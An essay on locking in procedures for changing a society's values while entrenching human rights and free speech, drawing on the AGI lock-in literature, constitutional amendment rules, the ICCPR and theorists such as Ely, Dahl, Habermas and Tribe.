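# Can a system lock in procedures for changing its values and still be bound by human rights and free speech?

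## What does it mean to lock in a procedure while leaving values open?

A constitution sets out how a society makes its laws, and usually how it may change the constitution itself. Many constitutions also forbid lawmakers to authorize certain acts, such as torture or the punishment of opinions. Some political philosophers, and some people who write about the very long-term future, would like to permanently fix the procedure by which a society revises its values, and leave the values themselves to later generations. They usually also want to exempt human rights and free speech from revision. Whether a society can leave its values open while protecting these rights permanently is an old problem in constitutional theory, and it gets harder the longer the arrangement has to last.

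Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman briefly outline the proposal in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The paper mainly argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. In a few lines on whether this is desirable, it mentions basic human rights as something people might want to enshrine for a very long time. It then suggests that it could be good for an institution to resist everything but "a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting and moral reflection.

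Locking in a procedure for changing values can conflict with enshrining rights. Suppose the voters, an endorsed source of change, vote to end one of the enshrined rights. If the institution complies, the right was never fixed. If it refuses, its founders endorsed voting only within limits, and someone has to explain where those limits came from.

### Two ways to define lock-in

In the Forethought paper, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the forecasts of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as chance. Human extinction would be a lock-in event. So would "global value lock-in", after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller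 set than before and is very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) described the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He defined lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote this definition in order to reject it, and their own depends on what will probably happen rather than on whether change is possible.

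The forecasting test and Ord's test can give different results. A country might let a bare majority abolish free speech at any time, yet have nobody who wants to after centuries of argument. Free speech there is locked in by the forecasting test but not by Ord's, since change would be easy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge a drawback of their forecasting definition, which is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from a thoughtful society that could still change its mind but probably won't. They accept this drawback because Ord's wording requires saying who could make the change, which is hard once there are agents designed to dislike certain changes.

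The LessWrong post *What is lock-in* collects several other definitions. In one, by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition also relies on a forecast, but it doesn't compare before and after, so the law of gravity would qualify. Riedel's earlier definition requires a single AI decision-maker at the top of the world order, with values that do not change, so it would exclude a world in which many states all keep the same rule.

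The before-and-after definition is the most useful here because it applies to one feature at a time. Founders might, for example, raise the chance that their country still makes its laws by voting in 500 years from 50 per cent to 98 per cent, without making the content of those laws any more predictable. That would lock in the procedure for making laws but not what the laws say. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for this when they describe institutions that are stable against some causes of change but not others. Locking in a procedure means preventing a society's rules from changing in any way except through that procedure.

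### A republic with three layers

A small republic might have an assembly of 100 members and a constitution of two articles. Article 1 forbids the state to punish anyone for expressing an opinion. Under Article 2, a constitutional amendment needs the votes of at least 67 members and then a majority of voters in a referendum. The assembly settles everything else by ordinary majority, including taxes, divorce and what children learn at school.

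Article 1 is a constraint because it limits what the assembly may decide. Article 2 is a procedure, and so is the rule that ordinary laws need an ordinary majority. The laws that these procedures produce, and the values that citizens bring to the voting, are at a lower level. These values also change for reasons that no constitution controls. One of Forethought's examples is that the printing press helped to spread Protestantism.

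*Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a handbook for people who draft constitutions, quotes at length the German constitutional scholar Dieter Grimm's argument for keeping the layers apart. A constitution settles the principles and procedures for political decisions, and election winners then decide within that framework. If they can change the framework in the same way as they act within it, Grimm argued, the difference between the framework and the decisions made within it disappears, and the constitution loses its function. He was speaking of constitutions generally, so his argument applies to both articles of the republic and gives no reason to treat Article 1 as more permanent than Article 2.

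As written, Article 1 is not permanent, because sixty-seven members and a referendum could lawfully repeal it. That should satisfy someone who wants only the procedures fixed, but someone who also wants free speech fixed will ask for an Article 3 that bars any amendment to Article 1. Nearly all the problems come from Article 3, including that it does not forbid its own repeal.

### Degrees of entrenchment

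Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary law. Founders can entrench constraints, procedures, both or neither, and to very different degrees. New Zealand's constitution consists almost wholly of ordinary statutes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* cites it as a reason to think that entrenchment may not be strictly necessary, though it is almost universal in modern constitutions.

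The usual first step up from an ordinary majority is a supermajority. According to Böckenförde, the most common requirements are three-fifths or two-thirds of the members of the legislature. When the threshold is a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 60 members of the republic's assembly vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain, the amendment wins three-quarters of the votes cast but fails, because Article 2 requires 67 votes.

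A toy model shows how a higher threshold protects more rules from change. Suppose seven legislators stand at points 1 to 7 on a line from wide powers to punish speech (point 1) to no such powers (point 7), and each votes for whichever rule is nearer their own point. If a change needs four votes, only a rule at point 4 is safe, because a majority will prefer to move any other rule towards the middle. If it needs five, every rule from 3 to 5 is safe. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* works through the case of six votes, which protects every rule from 2 to 6. If the rule is at point 2, for example, the legislators at 1 and 2 will oppose any move to the right, and two objectors are enough to block it. In general, with *n* legislators and *q* votes needed (*q* being more than half of *n*), the rules from point *n* − *q* + 1 to point *q* cannot be changed.

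So the threshold protects whatever rule is in place, whether a harsh one at point 2 or a liberal one at point 6. This protection depends on disagreement among the legislators. If all seven move to point 7, they will replace a harsh rule at point 2 even if the constitution requires unanimity.

A referendum adds voters to those who must agree to an amendment. About 40 per cent of constitutions provide for one somewhere in the amendment process, by Böckenförde's count. Australia, Denmark, Ireland and Japan require one for every amendment, while Austria, Jamaica, Latvia and Spain require one only for the most fundamental changes or for a total revision. A referendum can be easy to pass. In Botswana, several amendments passed in 2001 on a turnout of less than 5 per cent. Other rules make change nearly impossible. To extend the term of parliament beyond five years, Mauritius requires the agreement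 of every member of the legislature and then three-quarters of the votes in a referendum. Other countries rely on delay. In the Netherlands, parliament must approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between and a two-thirds majority in both houses the second time.

Many constitutions set several levels of difficulty for amendment. In Jamaica, an absolute majority in both houses can amend some provisions, others need two-thirds, and a last group needs two-thirds and a referendum. In South Africa, amending most of the constitution takes two-thirds of the National Assembly, but amending the founding principles, which include human dignity and the advancement of human rights, takes three-quarters. Böckenförde presents the South African scheme as an alternative to an outright ban on amendment, since it leaves the final decision to elected representatives.

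An outright ban on amendment is called an unamendable clause, or eternity clause. More than 70 constitutions had at least one when Böckenförde wrote, and Germany uses one to protect basic human rights. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* points out that even a consensus in parliament with strong popular support may not be enough to alter such a clause. This differs in kind from a very high threshold, because in the model with seven legislators, a unanimous vote can change any rule, whatever the voting requirement, unless the rule is unamendable.

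None of these degrees of legal entrenchment amounts to lock-in, which is a claim about what will probably happen. For example, a clause that no one may amend is fully entrenched, but it isn't locked in if the country is likely to have a coup within ten years.

### What the treaties protect

Two international texts give the phrase "human rights and free speech" most of its settled meaning. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1948 as a common standard for all nations, protects freedom of opinion and expression in Article 19. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is. The Assembly adopted the ICCPR in December 1966, in the same resolution as its companion, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966).

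Article 19 of the ICCPR treats opinion and expression separately. Everyone has the right to hold opinions without interference, and the article allows no exceptions. Everyone also has the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, in any medium and across borders, but states may restrict this right if the restriction is set out in law and is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

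The republic's Article 1 contains none of this. It is absolute, so the state could not punish a newspaper for calling for war. If the republic joined the ICCPR without reservation, it might well be in breach of Article 20. On the ICCPR's terms, an unlimited right to speak would conflict with the human rights that states have agreed to, although people who want to lock in human rights and free speech often speak as though the two always went together.

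Article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend some of its obligations when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, provided that the state officially proclaims the emergency and goes no further than the situation strictly requires. Even then, it cannot suspend the right to life; the bans on torture, slavery, servitude, imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract, and retroactive criminal law; the right to recognition as a person before the law; or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Under those conditions, however, it can temporarily suspend freedom of expression, peaceful assembly, freedom of association and the right to vote, all of which a society needs to change its values through debate and voting.

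The UN General Assembly's companion covenant recognises rights to work, social security, education and the highest attainable standard of health, and binds each state to realise them progressively, to the maximum of its available resources. A state can obey a ban on torture by not torturing anyone, but it needs doctors, taxes and a budget to fulfil a right to health. If the republic's founders made that right unamendable, they would decide in advance some of what the assembly exists to decide. The case for putting human rights beyond revision is therefore easiest to make for prohibitions, and it weakens as the list of protected rights grows.

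Fixed rights can still leave states room to change, at least toward stronger protection. The ICCPR allows the death penalty for "the most serious crimes" in countries that have not abolished it, but no state may invoke the article to delay abolition. This sets a minimum that states are free to exceed. The covenants can also be amended. Under the economic and social covenant, any state party may propose an amendment, and the Secretary-General must call a conference if a third of the parties want one.

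### Four questions inside one word

Someone who asks whether open procedures and fixed rights are compatible might be asking any of four questions, and answering yes to one settles little about the others. For example, an assembly of slaveholders could write a permanent ban on emancipation into its constitution. The ban might be coherent and clear, and it might last a century, but the assembly would still have had no right to make it.

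Whether a system can bind itself at all is a question of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* presents the puzzle of how law can limit government if government creates law. Thomas Hobbes thought that it could not. He argued that because the sovereign makes the laws, being subject to them means being subject to oneself, which is "not subjection but freedom from the laws" (quoted in the Encyclopedia's *Notes to Constitutionalism*). In the republic, the puzzle is whether the assembly and voters who adopted Article 3 can have any obligation to follow it when they could adopt something else.

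The moral question is whether a locked-in procedure may bind anyone, especially people who come later. Hohnerlein's *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* starts from the tension between entrenched norms and the democratic idea that new majorities should be able to revise the laws. Böckenförde narrows the worry to those not yet born. A people may perhaps waive its own right to change its rules, but it is much less clear that it can waive that right for its descendants.

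How much a fixed text locks in depends on how it is interpreted. The ICCPR forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment without specifying which punishments qualify. If the words mean what their drafters had in mind, fixing the text also fixes the moral opinions of 1966. If each generation may reinterpret the words, their meaning changes without any change to the text, and judges may end up making revisions that the assembly is not allowed to make.

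Entrenching a rule more deeply does not always make it safer in practice. Suber (1999) warned in *Amendment* that a constitution nobody can legally change cannot adapt, and that the risk of revolution grows as it becomes less suited to the country's circumstances. Article 3 would make it less likely that the republic loses free speech by amendment. But it might also make it more likely that people who want some other change, and have no legal way to make it, throw out the whole constitution, including free speech. We cannot work out by logic which effect is larger. We need to know how such clauses have fared in real countries and who will enforce them.

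## Why fix anything at all if values are meant to change?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people alive today should avoid settling the values of future generations. But he also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values" (quoted in Robin Hanson, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, 2022). This resembles Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates even the intolerant may lose its tolerance (discussed in Godfrey-Smith, *Expression Tolerance Autonomy*, 2026).

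A society can lock in a procedure without locking in what people decide by it, so the lock-in paradox is not a contradiction. But MacAskill still has to show that keeping values open to change requires locking in such a procedure.

His argument relies on cultural evolution, in which some cultures spread at the expense of others by conquering them, attracting immigrants, coping better with new environments or having more children. Under an "entirely laissez-faire approach", he expects that the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. He sees no reason to think the winners would be morally better, since a high birth rate or fast economic growth doesn't make a society's values right. He thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion, and that "certain forms of free speech" are crucial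 for better ideas to spread.

### What MacAskill would fix

MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which many ways of living exist side by side and people can compare them. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a sympathetic review of his book, lists free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities, which are largely self-governing communities that try out their own laws, among his proposals. A Happier World, a video channel that made a series about the book, cites the special economic zone China created around Shenzhen in 1979, whose more liberal economic policies inspired reforms across the country. MacAskill also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

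MacAskill proposes, as an ideal, a "long reflection", a stable period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Ord's strategy for humanity also includes a long reflection, once the risk of catastrophe is low and will stay low. MacAskill has since generalized the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which describes a society that is on track for a very good future without knowing what that future is. The long reflection is one form such a society could take. His provisional list of conditions includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and enough stability that these structures "cannot be easily overturned". That stability doesn't have to be permanent, so a two-thirds rule might be enough, and an unamendable clause goes further than the condition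 requires.

This reasoning supports some human rights better than others. A government that can jail its critics or cancel elections can stop people from revising their values, so the reasoning clearly supports rights against those powers. Rights to health care or social security are much less connected to keeping values open to revision. Torture can silence opponents, but most people would want to ban it even if it had no effect on what a society could later decide. Anyone who wants that ban to be permanent needs a reason besides the lock-in paradox.

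### The absorbing-state argument

The case for fixing something can also be made without any theory of how cultures spread. Probability theorists call a condition that a system can enter but not leave an absorbing state. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if society has some fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. For a closed regime, meaning one that prevents any further revision of a society's values, the argument has four premises:

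1. A society can come under a closed regime that nobody is able to end or reform.
2. In every century in which the society is still open, there is some chance that this happens, and the chance never falls below a fixed minimum.
3. The society has a very large number of centuries ahead of it.
4. Founders can reduce the chance by making some rules or institutions very hard to change.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a society open to every kind of change will almost surely end up closed. The advice that founders should fix something also requires premise 4.

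If the society has a probability *p* of closing in each century, the probability that it is still open after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows this probability for three illustrative values of *p*.

| Chance of closure per century | Still open after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
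| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At a 1 per cent risk per century, the society has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still being open after 100,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent per century. Over the next 200 years, however, a 1 per cent risk per century still leaves a 98 per cent chance of staying open. Someone drafting a constitution for the next few generations could reasonably give the argument little weight, unless they thought the risk in their own country was much higher.

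### Is the chance constant?

The results change a great deal if the risk keeps falling. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's calculation of existential risk, which for Ord includes an unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and falls by a tenth in each later one (to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on). The risks over all time then add up to 10 per cent, so humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

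A society has some chance of staying open forever only if the sum of its risks of closing over all future centuries is finite. Risks that fall too slowly to meet this condition can still be low enough for most purposes. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first century, one-half of 1 per cent in the second, one-third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the society will almost surely close at some point. But it would have about a 93 per cent chance of still being open after 100,000 years.

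We also don't know what the risk is, so the figure of 0.004 per cent is not a forecast. Suppose the risk is constant and equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent per century. The chance of still being open after 100,000 years is then about 45 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the risk is 0.01 per cent.

The risk will keep falling only if something lowers it. Ord suggests that a single action, such as building an institution to manage risk, can make many later centuries safer, so the risk could decline without ever-increasing effort. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more broadly that if a society reaches a point where closed regimes have become permanently very unlikely, at least some minimal stabilisation has already happened. That seems right, but a population deeply attached to free speech might provide this stability without any legal clause, so the argument doesn't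 show how much legal entrenchment would help.

### Is any regime inescapable?

Past regimes that were meant to last forever have not come close. The "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also report Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Even Confucianism, A Happier World's main example of value lock-in, lost its official position in China after about two thousand years.

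The philosopher Michael Plant (2023), in his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, doubts that the book contains any convincing historical example of people making an important, lasting change to the long-term future that would not have happened anyway. He writes that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that is short compared with a million years. His doubt weakens both premise 1 and premise 4. If nobody can make a tyranny last for 100,000 years, it's hard to see why anybody could make a bill of rights last that long.

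Defenders of premise 1 usually reply that the future may be different. Nazi Germany, the Aztecs and the Soviet Union faced pressure from outside, but a regime that governed the whole world would not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that advanced AI could make such a regime stable for millions of years. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that their claim assumes that most of the world's great powers agree to set up such a regime, which would be close to world peace. But agreement may not be the only route, and MacAskill thinks that conquest may well be the most likely one. Holden Karnofsky (2021) finds lock-in plausible, but called it a weak point in his wider argument about the importance of this century and described his earlier case for it as "pretty hand-wavy".

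The argument can survive some weakening of premise 1. Suppose an open society has a 1 per cent chance of closing each century and a closed one has a 5 per cent chance of reopening. The long-run share of time the society is open equals the chance of reopening divided by the sum of the two chances, which is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the chance of reopening is only 0.1 per cent, the share falls to about 9 per cent. The result depends on how much harder it is to leave a closed regime than to fall into one, and historically closed regimes have been fairly easy to leave by this standard.

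### The arithmetic of a permanent mistake

A constraint that nobody can ever remove is itself an absorbing state. If it is wrong, the society is stuck with it, so the arithmetic that justifies fixing some rules is also a reason not to fix too many. Suppose founders make ten rules unamendable and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. If later generations can add permanent rules but not remove them, and they add one per century with the same chance of error, the chance of at least one permanent mistake among the added rules is 92 per cent after 5,000 years.

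Whether a single permanent rule is worth the risk depends partly on how far ahead its founders look. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of closure from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent per century, but has a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake as bad as a closed regime. Over one century the rule is not worth adopting, because the founders would accept a 5 per cent risk to avoid a risk of about 1 per cent. It becomes worthwhile only after five to six centuries. If the mistake would be only a tenth as bad, the rule is worthwhile within the first century.

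Free speech does fairly well by this reasoning. A mistaken free speech clause might protect some harmful speech that a wiser society would ban, but people could still point out the mistake and argue about it, which they could not do under a permanent ban on criticising the state religion. They could not correct the mistake if the clause were impossible to amend, however, so founders have a reason to prefer one that is very hard to amend.

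### Openness as one more value

Openness favors some ways of life over others. In his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, the philosopher Joshua Stein points out that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, and that future generations may regret the open society MacAskill recommends. Stein still considers such a society the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

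MacAskill's defence is strongest when openness is reversible. People who inherit an open society and dislike it can then close it, while people who inherit a closed one may be unable to open it. But if the founders make openness permanent, people who regret it are stuck too. MacAskill could reply that an open society leaves room for closed communities, such as a monastery or a strict religious town, where people who regret openness could live without much of it. That would help those who want a closed life for themselves, but not those who think everyone ought to live that way.

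Schliesser makes the more political objection that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from the living, let alone future generations. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he adds that wanting a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded or unwilling to take moral risks. He borrows the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's idea that our basic interest is in not being forced to take part in ends we find repugnant, rather than in being able to choose our own. He predicts that people who feel a plan ignores their conscience will be indignant and resist it.

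Some evidence suggests he is right about the reaction. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that a decent number of people see plans to leave the choice to later generations as just another competing political opinion.

On its own, the complaint about consent would count against every option, since people who do not yet exist cannot consent to anything, and having no fixed rules would also shape their lives. The point about conscience is harder to answer. A believer who thinks religious doubt is a sin can live under a law that protects other people's right to express doubt, but may find it intolerable if the state sets out to make children question their faith. *Viatopia* recommends cultivating people's motivation to reflect on their values, which could amount to the second kind of policy, depending on how a government did it. I think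 Schliesser's objection is a good reason to fix the freedom to explore but not a duty to promote exploration.

Schliesser also observes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting value lock-in came about through conquest, and he takes this as a reason not to join "team lock-in". He would rather study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity. China's Hundred Schools of Thought, MacAskill's example of a culture still open to many possibilities, flourished while rival states were at war. Schliesser credits the absence of an empire, though he thinks diversity does not require permanent war. But institutions that prevent empire would also have to last to work. He and MacAskill seem to disagree more about what to preserve than about whether to preserve anything, with Schliesser putting more weight on keeping power divided.

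### When the protector is the danger

Hanson thinks MacAskill conflates two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation from them. In the other, nobody is in charge, and competition among many groups gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson doubts the takeover scenario, noting that firms, clubs and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change greatly.

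The absorbing-state argument fits a takeover much better than competition. Values that win by competition may lose their advantage when circumstances change, without a regime having to collapse first. Legal rights also do less to control competition. A constitution can stop a government from banning a minority's newspapers, but it can't stop the minority from shrinking because its children join the majority. MacAskill would still count that as a loss if the minority had the better values, which is why he wants limits on competition as well as protection for speech.

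Those limits worry Hanson most. A central power strong enough to hold a long reflection, or to stop countries from competing, would also be strong enough to freeze its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition, and he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

The same arithmetic applies to his worry. Suppose a world body cuts the outside risk of closure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent per century, but has a 0.5 per cent chance each century of becoming a closed regime itself. Humanity's chance of still being open after 10,000 years rises from 37 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the body's own risk is 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 30 per cent, which is lower than it would be without the body.

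Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against plans that need a new central authority, such as population limits for countries. It is weaker against a free speech clause in a national constitution, because the clause takes power away from the government. Some court or official still has to enforce the clause, though.

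## Are human rights part of a fair procedure or limits imposed on it?

A court that strikes down a popular law cancelling the next election protects the voters' power, even though it may seem to take power away from them. Some theorists generalise from cases like this and argue that basic rights are part of any fair procedure for making decisions, so a society that fixes its procedure has already fixed its rights. In the small republic with a free speech article and an amendment article, the free speech article would just spell out what a fair vote requires. This explains some rights well, but other rights have little to do with voting.

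### Courts that police the process

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely applied this view to the US Supreme Court. Judges have to interpret the vague clauses of the US Constitution, and many scholars wanted them to do so by looking for society's fundamental values. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, Ely (1978) argued that judges should leave the choice of values to elected politicians and make sure the process is open to everyone.

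He developed the idea from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). The Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" between states because the ban was rational, which was all the Court required. But in the footnote, the Court suggested that judges might look harder at laws that restrict the political processes voters could use to get bad laws repealed. Voters who dislike a law about milk can elect someone else, but if a law closes opposition newspapers, they may never get a fair chance to remove it.

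The footnote also mentioned laws directed at minorities who cannot defend themselves in politics because of prejudice. Ely's solution was to tie the interests of such groups to those of people with power. His example is *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Court struck down a Maryland tax on banks that the state had not chartered, including the Bank of the United States. The Court said Maryland could still tax the Bank's land as it taxed other land in the state. Either tax could in theory have ruined the Bank, but legislators could raise the land tax only by raising it for every landowner in Maryland, and those landowners could vote. Ely thought requiring equal treatment could protect minorities from abuses that no finite list of rights would cover.

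Ely supported his theory by going through the Constitution clause by clause. Five of the eleven amendments adopted between 1913 and 1978, when he was writing, extended the right to vote, and he read the protections of speech, press, assembly and petition as mainly a way to make government work. But he admitted exceptions. The framers valued religion for its own sake, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery because slavery was morally intolerable. He wrote that it would be a strained reading to say the amendment was adopted because slaves could not take part in politics. This is a large exception, since freedom from slavery is one of the least controversial human rights.

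### The rights that democracy needs

The political scientist Robert Dahl started from the idea of democracy instead of one country's constitution. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he asked what a process must be like if it treats citizens as political equals. Citizens need effective ways to take part, equal votes at the decisive stage, a chance to understand the issues, and control over what goes on the agenda, and nearly all adults must be included. Dahl argued that a large country can meet these standards only if it has:

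- elected officials, and free and fair elections
- a right to vote and to stand for office that covers nearly all adults
- freedom of expression
- sources of information that the government does not control
- freedom to form parties and other associations

A majority that takes away these rights damages the process that gives its decisions authority. Dahl therefore saw the rights as part of democracy rather than a restriction on it. He recognised that people also have important interests outside the democratic process, which need a different defence.

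Ely's argument protects a right only as far as the democratic process requires it. Voters need to be able to criticise the government, but it's less clear that they need novels or advertising. Ely did not want to limit the First Amendment to political speech, but he thought it was elitist to value free expression above all else, regardless of its role in government. He pointed out that Chief Justice Earl Warren, whose Court he admired, gave pornography much less protection than political speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers information and ideas of all kinds, so a society that locked in only the rights that elections require would lock in less protection for speech than the treaty provides.

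### From voting to private life

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished citizens' public autonomy, their freedom to make laws together, from their private autonomy, their freedom to run their own lives. He claimed that each presupposes the other, so popular rule requires private freedoms.

Habermas starts from the principle that a rule is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discussion. Citizens who want to govern themselves by law must first give one another the status of legal persons, with liberties of their own and access to courts. People who depend on an official's favour for their job or home can't participate independently in politics. But citizens have to work out the content of these liberties together. He gives the example of laws meant to protect working women, which sometimes made it harder for them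 to find jobs. He thought women themselves had to help decide which differences between the sexes the law should consider.

If Habermas is right, founders could fix broad categories of rights along with the procedure and leave later citizens to fill in the details. He described a constitution as a project that each generation continues. But his argument doesn't establish how much private freedom citizens need. A country could let people choose their jobs and homes, ban one small religion, and still have a mostly independent electorate.

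The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1996), in *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy*, defended a form of democracy in which citizens justify laws with reasons that others can accept as free and equal people. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* also treats giving reasons as the most important feature of such a democracy, and does not count purely procedural reasons, such as having a majority, as enough to justify a law.

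Cohen's argument for freedom of conscience applies, for example, to a believer who thinks she has a duty to pray in public. Most citizens want to ban the prayer because they think her religion is false. She can't accept that reason without giving up her faith, and she regards the duty as more binding than any ordinary preference. Even if she had a vote and a chance to speak, the majority has not treated her as an equal, because it has given her no reason she could accept. On this view, fair deliberation itself includes a right to worship.

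The same reasoning could support a ban on torture, since a victim could hardly accept any reason for being tortured. But then whether a procedure is fair depends on disputed judgments about which reasons people can accept. Suppose the majority bans a religious method of slaughter because it thinks the method causes animals needless pain. Some believers might accept that reason, since it isn't theological, but others would say it gives too little weight to their religious duty. People who disagree about whether religious freedom protects the method will probably also disagree about whether the procedure was fair.

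### Tribe's objection

In *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980), the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe argued that theories like Ely's depend on moral judgments they are meant to avoid. Some parts of the US Constitution, such as its protection of religion, openly favour particular values. He argued that even rules about trials and elections depend on a view of how a state should treat people. Writing election rules, for example, requires deciding who may vote and why each person's vote should count equally.

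Tribe's objection is especially strong against Ely's argument for protecting minorities. Catholics and pickpockets can both lose in the legislature, and both may face widespread hostility. Tribe argued that judges can't justify protecting only the Catholics without a view about which activities people have a right to pursue.

Ely anticipated part of this. He agreed that someone could call participation a value, but thought courts that protect participation support representative government, while courts that impose other values replace its decisions with their own. He added that judges, as political outsiders, are well placed to notice when insiders are keeping others out. This is a good reason for courts to protect elections in particular, but it doesn't help them decide which groups the law may rightly disadvantage, such as pickpockets, and which it may not, such as Catholics.

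A procedure that rests on moral judgments can still be worth locking in, but its founders have to defend those judgments. They may hope that people will agree about procedures more easily than about justice. Cohen's *Pluralism and Proceduralism* discusses the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who doubted that people with very different moral outlooks could agree on any substantive conception of justice. If Hampshire was right, founders have a reason to keep the procedure simple. But a simple procedure that includes little more than elections and political speech leaves out many human rights.

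### Making every principle provisional

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson respond to moral disagreement by treating no principle as final. In *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?* (2002), they describe a continuing process in which citizens, or representatives who answer to them, justify their decisions to one another, guided by principles that are "morally and politically provisional". In *Deliberative Democracy Beyond Process* (2003), they argue that this process needs substantive principles as well as procedural ones, and that the substantive principles are provisional too.

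A principle is morally provisional if a better argument could show that it is wrong. It is politically provisional if citizens can change it after deliberating. A principle can be provisional in one sense but not the other, because someone may still believe that torture is always wrong after a long public debate has gone the other way. A provisional principle can also be very firm, since a country could reconsider its ban on torture once in a generation and keep it every time.

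openDemocracy shows how this might work for committees on medical ethics. A committee proposes a policy, citizens respond, the committee revises it, and the cycle starts again, with every conclusion open to challenge in a later forum. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain questions about new treatments. It gives much less security to someone whom the state might torture before the next forum meets.

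Deliberation itself is also hard to make provisional under this proposal. Suppose citizens deliberate and decide that from now on a council will rule without giving reasons. If the decision stands, they lose the means to reconsider it. If it is invalid because later citizens must be able to deliberate, that requirement was never fully open to revision. Gutmann and Thompson can consistently leave the rules of deliberation open to improvement, but they need some deliberation to continue for every principle to stay provisional.

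### Which rights does the procedure need?

One way to sort rights is to imagine that a majority abolishes a right in a fair vote, then ask whether opponents could still campaign to restore it under the remaining rules. This test extends the concern in *Carolene Products* about laws that block their own repeal.

| Right | Could opponents still campaign to restore it? | Does fixing the procedure protect it? |
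|---|---|---|
| Voting, political speech, assembly, access to information | Often not, because they have lost the means | Yes, at least the core of each right |
| Freedom from torture | Yes, unless the state uses torture to frighten opponents | Only partly |
| Freedom of conscience | Usually, if believers keep their other political rights | Only if fair procedure includes something like Cohen's requirement |
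| Property | Usually, unless officials can punish critics by taking their homes or income | It depends on the property |

Torture shows why this sorting doesn't rank rights by importance. Suppose the republic's assembly allows the police to torture convicted kidnappers. Elections continue, newspapers attack the policy, and a new majority could end it next year. The procedure still works, even though people are being tortured. Ely read the US ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" partly as a protection against harsh treatment of people unlike the lawmakers. That protection would help if the police tortured only poor kidnappers, but not if they tortured all kidnappers.

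The Covenant's emergency rules are also evidence against treating procedural rights as the only fundamental ones, because they let states suspend the rights to speech, assembly and voting but never the ban on torture.

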